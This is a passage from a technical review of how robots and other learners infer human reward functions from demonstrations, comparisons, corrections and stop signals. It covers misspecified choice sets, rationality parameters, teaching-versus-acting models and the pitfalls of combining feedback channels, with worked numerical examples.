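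The slightly negative regret in A2 is odd because it means a wrong choice set helped. If the learner has the right β and a sound prior, no wrong choice set can beat the right one on average, because Bayes' rule already makes the best use of the evidence. But the simulated people never made mistakes, while the Boltzmann formula allows for them at any finite β. The comparison learner therefore also had a wrong human model, and adding options may have partly compensated for it. The effect is also small compared with the standard deviation between cases, which was 0.49.

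### Should the learner assume too many options or too few?

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed choice set, because it is more likely to include the options the person rejected. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend erring towards a small one. They consider people who control an assistive robot arm with a joystick and can't make it do what they want. In their example, somebody wants the robot to carry coffee upright, but the best they can manage is to spill three quarters of it.

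Suppose one candidate reward function adds the fraction of coffee spilled to the score and the other subtracts it. If the learner assumes the person could have spilled any amount from nothing to the whole cup, then at β = 5 the demonstration gives odds of 12 to 1 that they want to spill coffee. If it assumes they had to spill at least three quarters of the cup, the same demonstration gives odds of 3.5 to 1 that they want to avoid spilling.

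Jonnavittula and Losey's general argument assumes that the person always picks the best option, that the learner knows this, and that no two trajectories have the same score. Each reward function then gives the demonstration a likelihood of 1 if it is the best option in the assumed set, and 0 otherwise. Adding options can only change a likelihood from 1 to 0, so a set that is too large may rule out the true reward function and, in the worst case, leave the learner certain of a wrong one. Since removing options can only change a likelihood from 0 to 1, a learner whose set is too small at worst learns nothing. It cannot rule out the true reward function, because the demonstration is the best of everything the person could do and so is also the best of any smaller set that includes it.

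This worst case is an assumed set with only one option, the demonstration ξ itself:

P(ξ | r, β) = exp(β r(ξ)) / exp(β r(ξ)) = 1 for every r

The likelihood is the same for every reward function, so the posterior equals the prior. This holds for any β, even if the person isn't perfectly rational. It is safe only in that the demonstration can't mislead the robot. The robot still acts on its prior, and more demonstrations won't change that.

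A useful learner needs to assume that the person had more than one option but not every option. It can't wait for the person to show the limits of what they can do, because people try to demonstrate good behaviour. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a user with β = 5 could either tilt the cup or flip it over, the chance of seeing it flipped in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their learner therefore generates its own alternatives. It adds noise to the demonstrated path, and it looks for one similar path that needs fewer joystick commands and another that keeps the commands steadier. The learner compares the demonstration only with these alternatives, which represent what the person might have done with less care.

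They tested this on simulated people who could see only a little way ahead, reacted slowly, or could steer only one of three cars at a time. The method gave more probability to the true reward function than a learner that assumed people could demonstrate anything. They then asked ten students to teach a seven-jointed robot arm three tasks with a two-axis joystick. The researchers made each task impossible to demonstrate properly, for instance by linking the arm's movement to its rotation so that a cup tipped on its way across the table. After three to five demonstrations of each task, the method had a smaller error in the reward weights than the learner that assumed people could demonstrate anything, and lower regret measured against the best trajectory under the true reward function. It also beat a version that used only the noisy alternatives, and the students preferred it.

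The study favoured the method, because in every task the demonstrations fell short in the way the method assumes. It didn't include someone who could hold the cup level but didn't mind a tilt. Such a person may give the same demonstration as someone who wants the cup upright but can't hold it level, and the learner would wrongly infer that they want it upright. With coffee this mistake does little harm, but it might do more in a task where extra precision takes time.

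The results of Freedman and colleagues don't really favour large sets either. If a learner is in B3, adding all the person's real options to its set moves it to B2, where the mean regret is 0.23, while removing all the options the person didn't have moves it to A1, where the mean regret is 0.04. The difference could be chance, but it gives no reason to prefer the larger set. However, it is hard to know which options to remove. A small set that keeps an imaginary option and drops a real one is still in B3, so Jonnavittula and Losey's guarantee holds only if the person really had every option in the set.

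### Which error makes the learner overconfident?

The two papers contradict each other here. In Freedman and colleagues' grids, leaving out real options made the learner overconfident, lowering its entropy by 0.26 on average in A1, and adding options made it underconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey prove the reverse and also found it in their simulations, which included people who make mistakes.

The proof depends on likelihoods being either 0 or 1. At a finite β, adding an option to the assumed set multiplies the odds of reward function r₁ against r₂ by

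(1 + w₂) / (1 + w₁)

where w₁ is the new option's exponential weight under r₁, divided by the total weight of the options already in the set, and w₂ is the same under r₂. The new option counts against whichever reward function rates it more highly relative to the others. If this is the reward function the learner already favours, confidence falls, and if it is the other one, confidence usually rises.

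The mug example shows both effects. Suppose the owner considers all three original options, the way round is clear, and the owner takes it. With β = 1, the correct odds are 2.2 to 1 for "careful". A learner that leaves out "stops before the rug" gets 2.7 to 1, which is overconfident, as in A1. A learner that leaves out "straight across" gets 1 to 1, because careful and hurried owners give the two remaining options the same scores. This is underconfident, as Jonnavittula and Losey predict. At very high β, leaving out the stop makes no difference, and only the underconfidence remains.

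So neither pattern is a general rule, and sets with one option confirm this. With an even prior, a learner that assumes the person had one option can't be overconfident. If the person really had only one option, as the shopper did, the correct posterior is the prior, so a learner that draws any conclusion from the choice is overconfident.

This doesn't explain everything, because Jonnavittula and Losey's simulated users often couldn't give the best demonstration, much as in B2, where Freedman and colleagues usually found underconfidence. The results probably differ because Freedman and colleagues removed options at random, while the simulated users had consistent limits. People look careless when options are missing at random, but if the same options are always missing, they seem to be avoiding them by preference. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly on robots.

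Economists have studied the random case in more detail, because their logit model of consumer choice is the Boltzmann formula. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, simulated 1,000 consumers who each made ten choices from up to five products. They then estimated how much the consumers cared about a product feature, assuming everyone could choose from all five. The estimate was 11% too low when 10% of consumers lacked one random product, and 36% too low when half of them did. It was 57% too low when 30% of consumers had only two products. When they instead built each consumer's choice set from products that the consumer had bought, the average error was 1.3% or less.

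This supports small sets, but the way the analyst selects the options matters too. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, objects to the survey's claim that any subset of the real options will do. If the analyst uses a subset D, the correct probability of choice c is

P(c | D) ∝ exp(r(c)) × π(D | c)

where π(D | c) is the probability that the analyst would have ended up with D if the person had chosen c. This factor cancels if it is the same for every option in D, for example if the analyst always adds two of the other nine options at random. Otherwise, leaving it out can bias the result, however much data there is. Jonnavittula and Losey build their alternatives from the demonstration itself, so a different demonstration would have produced a different set, but their likelihood has no correction for this.

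Sets built from past choices have a similar weakness. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, simulated people who considered ten options out of 100. Assuming that they considered all 100 led to a 32% error in the ratio of two preference weights. Building the set from the current choice and five earlier ones reduced the error to under 5% when the options stayed the same between choices. When the options' features changed between choices, the error was 13% in the other direction.

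Some learners avoid guessing the person's options. The robot in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) ignores the person's actions and learns only how close each situation is to the end of the task. During practice, it also gives credit to new situations that lie between familiar ones, so it can find shortcuts the joystick didn't allow. On a real arm, the method moved an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 when imitating the person. It assumes that the person cares about reaching the goal and that any slowness comes from the controls. If a careful owner steered the coffee robot round the rug, the robot would probably treat the detour as a limitation of the controls and cut straight across.

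### Comparisons, corrections and stops

The robotics experiments on wrong choice sets used only demonstrations, so the claims here about other kinds of feedback are inferred from the formula. Even when a person compares videos of two options, the machine can be wrong about the choice set if the person looked away during one of them.

For a correction, the choice set contains every push the person could have given the robot arm, which depends on their strength, their reach and how soon they noticed the problem. A weak push may express a mild preference or come from a weak person, but a learner built on the assumption that everybody can push hard will always treat it as a mild preference. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) combines these three kinds of feedback. When people rank trajectories, the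 options they saw are known, but for demonstrations and corrections the learner generates the alternatives by slightly deforming what the person did.

Someone who isn't watching a robot can only leave the stop button alone, even though the two options behind a stop signal look as explicit as those in a comparison. Suppose the coffee robot crosses the rug while its owner is in another room, and the learner assumes the owner could have stopped it. At β = 1, a careful owner would let the robot carry on 38% of the time and a hurried one 82% of the time, so the learner infers odds of 2.2 to 1 that the owner is in a hurry. After five such unseen trips, the odds are 48 to 1.

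## What happens when the machine misreads whether a person is teaching or just acting?

A learner can be right about how reliable a person is and which options they had, and still make mistakes because it misjudges whether they were teaching or just acting. A literal learner assumes everybody is just acting, and a pedagogic learner assumes everybody is teaching.

### Two readings of one walk

Milli and Dragan define these people and learners in a chain, where each formula uses the one before it. With d for the demonstration and an even prior over reward functions:

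- literal person: H₀(d | r) ∝ exp(β r(d))
- literal learner: L₀(r | d) ∝ H₀(d | r)
- pedagogic person: H₁(d | r) ∝ L₀(r | d)
- pedagogic learner: L₁(r | d) ∝ H₁(d | r)

In their grass example, a literal learner that sees somebody on the pavement infers odds of 2 to 1 that grass is off limits, so it gives "grass is fine" a probability of 1/3. If it sees them on the grass, that probability is 1. Pedagogic people who may use the grass choose between the two paths in proportion to these probabilities, so they take the pavement only a quarter of the time instead of half. A pedagogic learner that sees somebody on the pavement therefore infers odds of 4 to 1 that grass is off limits.

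Some teachers may favour the clearest demonstration more strongly than this. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016) represents the strength of that preference by raising L₀(r | d) to a power α. The odds in the grass example then become 3^α + 1 to 1, which is 4 to 1 at α = 1 and 244 to 1 at α = 5. As α grows further, choosing the pavement approaches proof that grass is off limits.

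A learner that reads a teacher's behaviour literally is less sure than it should be, while one that reads a non-teacher's behaviour pedagogically is too sure. If grass was fine and the person just happened to take the pavement, the second learner is wrongly sure that grass should be avoided.

The formula for H₁ describes a person who cares only about being understood. Applied to the coffee robot with β = 1, it predicts that a careful owner will stop before the rug as often as go round it, 43% of the time each, because both are equally good evidence of care. Only one of them delivers the coffee. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, avoid this by letting the person value the task as well. At every step the person receives

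r′ = r + κ × (the learner's new belief in the true reward function − its old belief)

where κ says how much they care about teaching. Milli and Dragan use this version in their experiments.

### Which mistake is worse?

Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that covers any situation where the person and the learner share the same payoff. The payoff U could be the reward the robot earns or the accuracy of the learner's conclusion, averaged over the possible reward functions. They assume that each learner responds in the best possible way to the kind of person it expects. They also assume that a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal person does. The proof then takes three lines:

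- U(H₁, L₁) ≥ U(H₁, L₀), because L₁ is the best response to H₁.
- U(H₁, L₀) ≥ U(H₀, L₀), because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with L₀.
- U(H₀, L₀) ≥ U(H₀, L₁), because L₀ is the best response to H₀.

A literal learner paired with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic learner paired with a non-teacher. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal reading is more robust and suggest it may be the safer choice.

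That conclusion needs a qualification, because the two mismatched pairs contain different people. In the grass example, suppose the payoff is the chance that the learner names the right reward function. Both learners guess "off limits" after seeing the pavement and "fine" after seeing the grass. With an even prior and α = 1, each is right 7/8 of the time with a teacher and 3/4 of the time with a non-teacher. Misreading the person in either direction doesn't lower the payoff here, but the mismatched pairs score differently because teachers give clearer demonstrations.

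To measure the loss from a misreading, you have to keep the person fixed and change the learner. Suppose the payoffs are 10, 5, 4 and 3, which satisfy the ranking. Reading a teacher literally lowers the payoff by 5, from 10 to 5, and reading a non-teacher pedagogically lowers it by 1, from 4 to 3. The literal learner still has the better worst case, 4 against 3, and its worst case is never lower under any payoffs that satisfy the ranking. But with these payoffs, the pedagogic learner does better on average if more than one person in six is a teacher.

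*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that this can happen in a block-building task. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, with one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses one. Someone who wants the wide shape puts their block at the side, but someone who wants the tall one can put it in either place, so a block at the side is like a walk on the pavement.

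Suppose the learner starts with a 30% probability for the wide shape. If the person puts a block at the side, a literal learner raises this to 46%, which is still under half, so the robot puts its own block on top. If the person puts their block on top, the robot puts its block at the side. Either way they end up with the tall shape, even if the person wants the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this happens whenever the starting probability is below one third, however reliable the learner thinks the person is. A pedagogic learner takes "side" to mean wide and "top" to mean tall, so a person who knows this code can get either shape without losing any points.

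With the 30% prior, the four payoffs, in Milli and Dragan's order, are 2, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.3. Reading a teacher literally lowers the payoff by 0.6, and reading a non-teacher pedagogically lowers it by 0.1. With a 10% prior, the reductions are 0.2 and 0.7, so which mistake is worse depends on the learner's prior.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the pedagogic reading gives people more control over the robot even when the learner's model of them is inaccurate. That is true for people who know the code. But if someone who doesn't know it wants the tall shape and happens to put their block at the side, the robot will infer with certainty that they want the wide one, and that is what they will get. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's calculations and simulations don't include such a person.

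### What real people did

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on demonstrations from the second experiment in *Showing versus Doing*. Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and excluded two because of missing data. The participants moved a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were harmless, and each of the three other colours was either safe or took away 2 points per step, which makes eight possible reward functions. Each participant played one round with each reward function and knew which colours were safe in that round. Half only collected points, each worth two cents. The others were also told that a partner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards their own bonus.

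The teaching group visited a wider variety of safe colours than the other group and sometimes went back and forth between them. They returned to already visited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 in the other group. Their scores were not detectably lower. A standard literal learning algorithm inferred the reward function more accurately from their routes than from the other group's, as expected from the second line of the proof.

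Milli and Dragan then gave both groups' routes to a literal and a pedagogic learner, and counted how often each learner's most probable reward function was the true one. The pedagogic learner did significantly worse with non-teachers than the literal learner did with teachers, which fits the ranking. But the literal learner was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic learner with teachers, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. According to the first line of the proof, the pedagogic learner should be more accurate with teachers, and with simulated teachers it was. The real teachers must therefore have differed from the pedagogic model in a way that affected the learner's accuracy.

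Some people in the teaching group may not have been teaching. The pedagogic model described only 70.0% of that group better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model described 89.7% of the non-teaching group better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a teaching group in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and just acting from step to step. The best fit for the group was an even split, but individuals varied a lot, with some near each extreme. In simulation, the pedagogic learner was 97% accurate with people who all split evenly and 90% accurate with people who varied as much as the real ones.

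Even a mixture with 1% of one model and 99% of the other described the teaching group far better than either model alone. This is probably because people sometimes do things to which one model gives almost no probability. If an action has a probability of one in a million under the literal model and 30% under the pedagogic one, adding 1% of the pedagogic model raises the predicted probability to 0.3%, 3,000 times higher. Every such action counts heavily against a pure model, just as every mistake counts heavily against a learner that assumes a high β.

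Mixed behaviour explains only part of the result. At 90% accuracy, the pedagogic learner would still have beaten the literal one, but with real teachers it didn't. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in other ways, which hurt the pedagogic learner more than the literal one. *Showing versus Doing* gives an example. In its first experiment, participants showed a partner which of three squares was the goal. For one of the squares, the pedagogic model predicted no difference between teachers and non-teachers, but the teachers more often took a path with several turns (0.83 such paths per person, compared with 0.26). A learner that relies on the model has no good way to interpret these extra turns.

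The pedagogic model's settings may also be partly to blame. Milli and Dragan took them from Ho and colleagues, who chose them because the simulated routes looked similar to people's. A pedagogic learner with fitted settings might have done better.

Human observers seem to benefit from assuming that a person is teaching. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed each of the 464 routes to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Some were told that the person on the grid was trying to show them the safe colours, and the others were told nothing. Routes from the teaching group raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of about 1.5, and believing that the person was teaching raised them by a factor of 1.14. The study found no sign that this belief did harm when the person hadn't been teaching, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule it out.

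Ho and colleagues also report that simulated literal and pedagogic observers followed the same general pattern on these routes, which is hard to reconcile with Milli and Dragan's finding. A difference in scoring may explain some of the conflict, because Ho and colleagues used the probability of being right about a single colour, while Milli and Dragan required all three to be right. The literal learner's advantage with real teachers is therefore weak evidence for reading everybody literally, though there is better evidence that the pedagogic learner does badly with non-teachers.

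### A better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan show that choosing the human model that best predicts what people do can make the learner worse at inferring what people want. Their abstract example works equally well with the coffee robot. Three owners in a hurry and six careful ones each steer the robot once, and some of them clip the edge of the rug.

| | Hurried owners: across, clip, round | Careful owners: across, clip, round |
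|---|---|---|
| What they did | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 4 |
| Model 1 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| Model 2 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |

A model's predictive likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the nine routes, given what each owner wanted. It is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033, for Model 1, and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, for Model 2. Model 1 predicts the routes better, with a likelihood four times as high.

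The inferential likelihood runs the other way. It multiplies the probabilities that the learner gives to what each owner really wanted, after seeing the route. Under both models, going across or going round settles the question, so only the three owners who clipped the rug matter. With an even prior, Model 1 leaves the learner at 1/2 for each of them, which gives (1/2)³ = 1/8. Model 2 makes "careful" twice as probable as "in a hurry", which gives 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27. This is about 0.148, compared with 0.125, so the worse predictor leads to the better inference. (The paper prints the exponent as 3 instead of 2. This is a slip, and with that exponent the result would be 8/81, or 0.099, and the claim would fail.)

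Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly but loses because the learner's prior is wrong. The learner assumes that half of the owners are careful when two thirds are, and Model 2's error happens to compensate. With the correct prior, Model 1 scores 4/27, or about 0.148, and Model 2 falls to 16/125, or 0.128.

A wrong prior can't explain Milli and Dragan's experimental result, because every participant played each of the eight reward functions once and the learners started with an even prior. A better predictor can be worse for inferring rewards even when the prior is right. Suppose two careful owners and two hurried ones all drive slowly, and three of the four take the route they prefer. One model predicts the slow driving perfectly but treats the route as a coin toss. Another treats speed as a coin toss but expects people to take their preferred route three times out of four. The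 first has a predictive likelihood of 1/16, more than nine times the second's, but the learner can't use it to infer anything about the rug. Its inferential likelihood is also 1/16, or 0.063, while the second's is 27/256, or 0.105.

Something similar may have happened on the coloured tiles. The pedagogic model might predict teachers' wandering and looping well but still be wrong about what the loops indicate about the colours. Choosing the model with the highest inferential likelihood might help, but Milli and Dragan point out that this likelihood is harder to compute, because every term involves all the candidate reward functions at once.

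### Working out who is teaching

Instead of assuming that everybody teaches or that nobody does, a learner can infer each person's habits along with their reward function. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, propose a learner with a joint posterior over the reward parameters θ and the teaching strategy φ:

P(θ, φ | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | θ, φ) × P(θ, φ)

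They illustrate it with a robot that sorts screws into short and long. A person points to a short screw, which may be the longest one that counts as short, chosen to teach the robot the cut-off, or any short one at random. Suppose there are ten screws from 1 to 10 mm, every cut-off is equally likely, and the person points to the 4 mm screw. If they are teaching, the cut-off is certainly 4 mm. If they chose at random, it could be anything from 4 to 10 mm, with a 23% probability that it is 4 mm. A learner that considers both strategies equally likely gives a 4 mm cut-off a probability of 60%.

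The person's next choice helps show which strategy they are using. If they point to the 4 mm screw again, teaching becomes much more likely, and the probability of a 4 mm cut-off rises to 89%. If they point to the 2 mm screw, they can't be a consistent teacher, and the probability falls to 33%. A learner that had assumed teaching from the start would have no explanation for the 2 mm choice.

Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 people on their version of this task, and the joint learner made fewer sorting errors than learners that assumed a fixed strategy. When 90% of people pointed out the most informative screws but the joint learner initially treated both strategies as equally likely, it started behind the fixed learners but overtook them after a few rounds. The joint learner also lost less reward than the fixed learners in simulated grids where people's habits varied continuously.

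All of these people were simulated, and most followed one of the learner's candidate strategies. On the real demonstrations, Milli and Dragan's pedagogic learner did no better when they gave it the mixed model of teaching and literal behaviour. Real teachers may also be hard to recognise from a single route. In *Communication in Action*, a simulated observer that was unsure of the person's intentions gave the teaching group only a slightly higher probability of teaching.

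### Teaching through one channel but not another

When a robot learns from several kinds of feedback, it has to judge for each kind whether the person is teaching or just acting. Somebody might plan a demonstration carefully to teach the robot, answer comparisons without much thought, and press stop only because they want the robot to stop.

Channels also differ in how much room they leave for teaching. A comparison leaves very little, because the learner has already picked the two options. When the coffee robot's owner chooses between going round and going across, the more informative answer is also the one they prefer. At α = 1 the pedagogic formula gives the same 73% as the literal one, and raising α has the same effect as raising β. Misreading somebody's comparisons as teaching is therefore much like overestimating their reliability.

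Stop signals are riskier because a teacher's choice not to press the button also conveys information. Suppose the robot crosses the rug and nobody presses stop. At β = 1, a literal learner gets odds of 2.2 to 1 that the owner is in a hurry. A pedagogic learner that assumes α = 5 gets 89 to 1, because a teacher who minded the marks would almost certainly have pressed the button. If the owner was in another room and didn't see the crossing, it misleads the pedagogic learner more than five such crossings would mislead the literal learner.

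Nobody seems to have tested how people mix teaching and ordinary behaviour across channels such as demonstrations, comparisons and stops. In two studies that compare demonstrations with language, Sumers notes that earlier research had mostly studied one way of teaching at a time. More recent work on combining feedback doesn't test this either. Metz and colleagues generally assume that a demonstration is the best behaviour under the person's own reward function, which is the literal reading.

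Larian and colleagues come closer to testing this. Their teacher is a program that picks the most informative environments first and then the most informative demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops within them. The learner interprets all the feedback literally, yet it had lower regret in new environments than a learner that received the same amount of feedback chosen uniformly. This suggests that literal learners can do well with good teachers, but the program has an exact model of how the learner will interpret each piece of feedback, which people don't have.

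The closest evidence from real people concerns two kinds of language. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, study a speaker who helps a listener choose mushrooms. The speaker can give an instruction, such as which mushroom to pick, or a description, such as how good or bad blue mushrooms are. Instructions work best if the listener will make only one choice, and descriptions work best if it will make many choices alone. The speaker therefore maximises

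U = (1/H) × reward now + (1 − 1/H) × reward in future choices

where H is the number of choices the speaker has in mind. A listener that assumes the wrong H misreads the message, because an instruction meant for the mushrooms at hand says less about mushrooms in general. Sumers and colleagues cite Milli and Dragan's warning about this kind of mistake, and find that a listener can reduce the risk by inferring H and the reward function together. In an experiment with human speakers, their listener successfully recovered the reward functions. But both kinds of message were deliberate, so the listener never had to decide whether somebody was communicating at all.

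Teaching also undermines the independence that the product rule assumes. In the formula with κ, people gain from teaching only as much as it improves the learner's belief, and that improvement depends on what the learner has already learned from the other channels. Someone who thinks the learner already knows about the grass has no reason to demonstrate it, so they go back to literal behaviour.

Suppose a person is allowed to walk on the grass and, when asked to compare a grass path with a pavement path, picks the grass. If the penalty for walking on off-limits grass is 2 points and β = 1, this answer gives odds of 4.2 to 1 that grass is allowed. The person considers the matter settled and later happens to take the pavement. If the learner interprets that walk literally, the odds still favour the right conclusion by 2.1 to 1. But if it interprets the walk as teaching, with α = 5, it treats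 the walk as 244 to 1 evidence that grass is off limits, which brings the overall odds to 58 to 1 in favour of that wrong conclusion.

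## Why can adding a second kind of feedback make a modelling error matter more?

A machine that learns from one kind of feedback can often compensate for an error in its model of the human by rescaling the reward. When it learns from two kinds, the same reward function has to fit both, so a rescaling that compensates for an error in one can worsen the fit to the other.

### What the learner settles on

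The product rule multiplies likelihoods, so taking logarithms gives a sum with one term for each piece of feedback. Suppose channel i supplies nᵢ pieces. Let pᵢ stand for the real probabilities of people's responses in that channel, and qᵢ(r) for the probabilities that the human model predicts if r is the reward function. As nᵢ grows, the average log-likelihood of r approaches a constant minus the KL divergence between pᵢ and qᵢ(r). The constant is the same for every r, and the influence of the prior fades as feedback accumulates. With plenty of data, the learner therefore ends up near the reward function that minimises

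Σ nᵢ × KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ(r)), summed over the channels

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves the result for a single source of data. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives a preliminary extension to observations that follow different distributions, as comparisons and demonstrations do.

If every human model is right, every divergence is zero at the true reward function, so their sum is zero there too. If one model is wrong, its divergence may be lowest at a different reward function, and the learner then chooses a compromise between the models.

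How far the compromise leans towards a channel depends on how much data the channel has and on its assumed β. Take comparisons between two options that differ by one unit of a single feature, whose weight is w. The slope of the channel's log-likelihood, which is its pull on w, is

nᵢ × βᵢ × (observed share choosing the option with more of the feature − predicted share)

The estimate is a compromise between the weights that the channels favour. How strongly a channel holds the estimate near its own favoured weight grows with nᵢ × βᵢ², so doubling the number of answers doubles its influence, while doubling the assumed β quadruples it. If people's real β is 0.25 and the learner assumes 1, each answer has as much influence as 16 answers would under the right value. Demonstrations also carry more weight than their number suggests if the learner treats every step as a choice, because ten demonstrations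 of 50 steps then contribute as many factors to the product as 500 comparisons.

### How a harmless error becomes a harmful one

A wrong β is harmless when the learner has ample data from only one kind of feedback, because rewards can be rescaled freely. Skalse and Abate show that a learner using the Boltzmann formula is sure to recover the right ranking only if the person also follows the formula. The person's β can have any value and can even depend on what they want, but any other departure from the formula can change the ranking.

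Economists use the same rescaling to estimate what people will pay for something. Their models measure each preference only relative to the size of the random errors in people's choices, as the software paper *logitr* (2022) explains. Dividing the weight on a feature by the weight on price leaves an amount of money, because the same unknown error size applies to both weights and cancels out.

The modelling error can be larger in one feedback channel than in another. Suppose safety and speed are each worth 1 point per unit. In channel A, people compare routes that differ by one unit of safety, and they answer carefully (β = 1). In channel B, they compare routes that differ by one unit of speed, and they answer hastily (β = 0.25). The learner has unlimited data and assumes β = 1 for both channels.

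The robot's data show people choosing the safer route 73.1% of the time in one comparison and the faster route 56.2% of the time in another. Under its human model, these shares imply a weight of 1 for safety and 0.25 for speed. The robot must then choose between one more unit of safety and two more units of speed. People value the safety at 1 point and the speed at 2, but the learned weights give 1 and 0.5, so the robot always picks safety, which is worth 1 point less to people.

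In general, each inferred weight equals the true weight × the true β / the assumed β. The first row of this table is the case above, and the others vary the βs:

| True β for A and B | Assumed β for A and B | Inferred weights for safety and speed | One unit of safety or two of speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.25 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.25 | Safety (wrong) |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | Speed (right) |
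| 1 and 0.25 | 4 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | Speed (right) |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 1 | 1 and 0.25 | Safety (wrong) |

The ranking depends only on the ratio of the βs, so the robot still chooses correctly in the third row, where both assumed values are four times too high. Suppose a designer starts from the second row, measures people's β in channel A and corrects it, but leaves the default in channel B. This gives the last row, where the human model is more accurate but the robot starts choosing wrongly.

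The data don't reveal the mistake. At the inferred weights, the learner predicts the answers in each channel perfectly, so both divergences are zero, and more answers of the same kind only make it more confident. Giving channel B less influence doesn't help either. *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (Frazier and Nott, 2022) describes how to do this by raising each data source's likelihood to its own power, called a learning rate. A learning rate of 0.1 makes 1,000 answers count as much as 100, but it doesn't change which weight fits them best. Since channel B provides the only evidence about speed, the learner still infers 0.25.

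The error shows up only if some feedback involves both features. Suppose people also choose between one unit of safety and two of speed, this time with β = 1. They choose speed 73.1% of the time, but the inferred weights of 1 for safety and 0.25 for speed predict only 37.8%. No pair of weights fits all three kinds of question, so the best fit depends on how many of each there are. With equal numbers, safety and speed both get a weight of 0.73, and the robot correctly prefers the two units of speed. With one trade-off question for every 20 of each other kind, the weights are 0.93 for safety and 0.36 for speed, and the robot still wrongly prefers the unit of safety.

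Some researchers already give different sources of data their own βs. *Multitask Learning Deep Neural Networks to Combine Revealed and Stated Preference Data* (2019) describes how economists who combine people's real purchases with their survey answers include a scale factor for the difference in error size. In robotics, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses two sets of demonstrations, one given at the start and another after the robot has asked about particular features. People pay attention to different features in each set, so the method gives each its own list of βs but assumes the same underlying reward function. This suggests that the ratio problem can arise even within one kind of feedback. If people demonstrating a route attend closely to safety and barely notice speed, a learner with a single β will underrate speed.

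### Why one channel was enough to do harm in simulation

Ghosal and colleagues found that a wrong β can do harm with one channel. This is consistent with the result about unlimited data, because their learners had only five pieces of feedback and candidate reward functions of equal length, and either limit can make a wrong β harmful.

Five answers are too few to show that a person errs 44% of the time, so the learner barely shrinks the weights. It treats the answers, including any mistakes, as almost fully reliable.

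Fixing the length of the reward function causes harm even with unlimited data. Suppose safety is worth 3 points per unit and speed 1, and people answer equal numbers of questions about each, with β = 0.25. They choose the safer route 67.9% of the time and the faster one 56.2%. A learner that assumes β = 1 and can use weights of any size infers weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps the correct ratio of 3 to 1. If the learner can only consider reward functions as long as the true one, the best fit is about 3.14 and 0.39, a ratio of 8 to 1. The robot then prefers one unit of safety to four units of speed, although people value the safety at 3 points and the speed at 4.

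The ratio changes because the learner can't make both weights small. Raising the weight on safety from 3 to 3.14 barely changes the predicted share for safety, which is already about 95%. The smaller weight on speed lowers the predicted share for speed from 73% to 60%, much closer to the 56% observed. These changes improve the fit but distort the learned trade-off between safety and speed.

Skalse and Abate write that restricting the set of candidate reward functions leaves their results largely unaffected. However, their definition of robustness requires that some candidate reproduce the person's behaviour exactly. No candidate meets this requirement when people are noisier than the learner assumes and every candidate has the same length.

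### When two channels contradict each other

In the safety and speed example, the channels didn't conflict, because each concerned a different weight. When two channels give incompatible evidence about the same weight, multiplying them can produce a confident answer that neither supports.

Suppose the coffee robot is learning how many points each mark on the rug costs. Demonstrations give an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and stop signals give an estimate of 10, also with a standard deviation of 1. If both likelihoods are bell curves and the prior is flat, their product is another bell curve with

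mean = (0/1² + 10/1²) / (1/1² + 1/1²) = 5

standard deviation = 1 / √(1/1² + 1/1²) ≈ 0.71

The learner is now 95% sure that the penalty for a mark is between 3.6 and 6.4 points. With either channel alone, it would have practically ruled out 5 points, the middle of that range, because 5 is five standard deviations from each channel's estimate.

The new standard deviation doesn't depend on how far apart the estimates are. It would be 0.71 if both estimates had been 5, or if one had been 0 and the other 1,000. The disagreement does make the product's peak about 72 billion times lower than it would be if the estimates agreed. But Bayes' rule rescales the posterior so that it adds up to 1, which removes the only trace of the disagreement.

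Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from language may infer with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from behaviour may infer with high confidence that she prefers cake. She may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. Either way, at least one method reaches a wrong conclusion with high confidence. Every candidate reward function then has a very low likelihood under one of the two models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that multiplying the two likelihoods and rescaling the result will probably produce "garbage".

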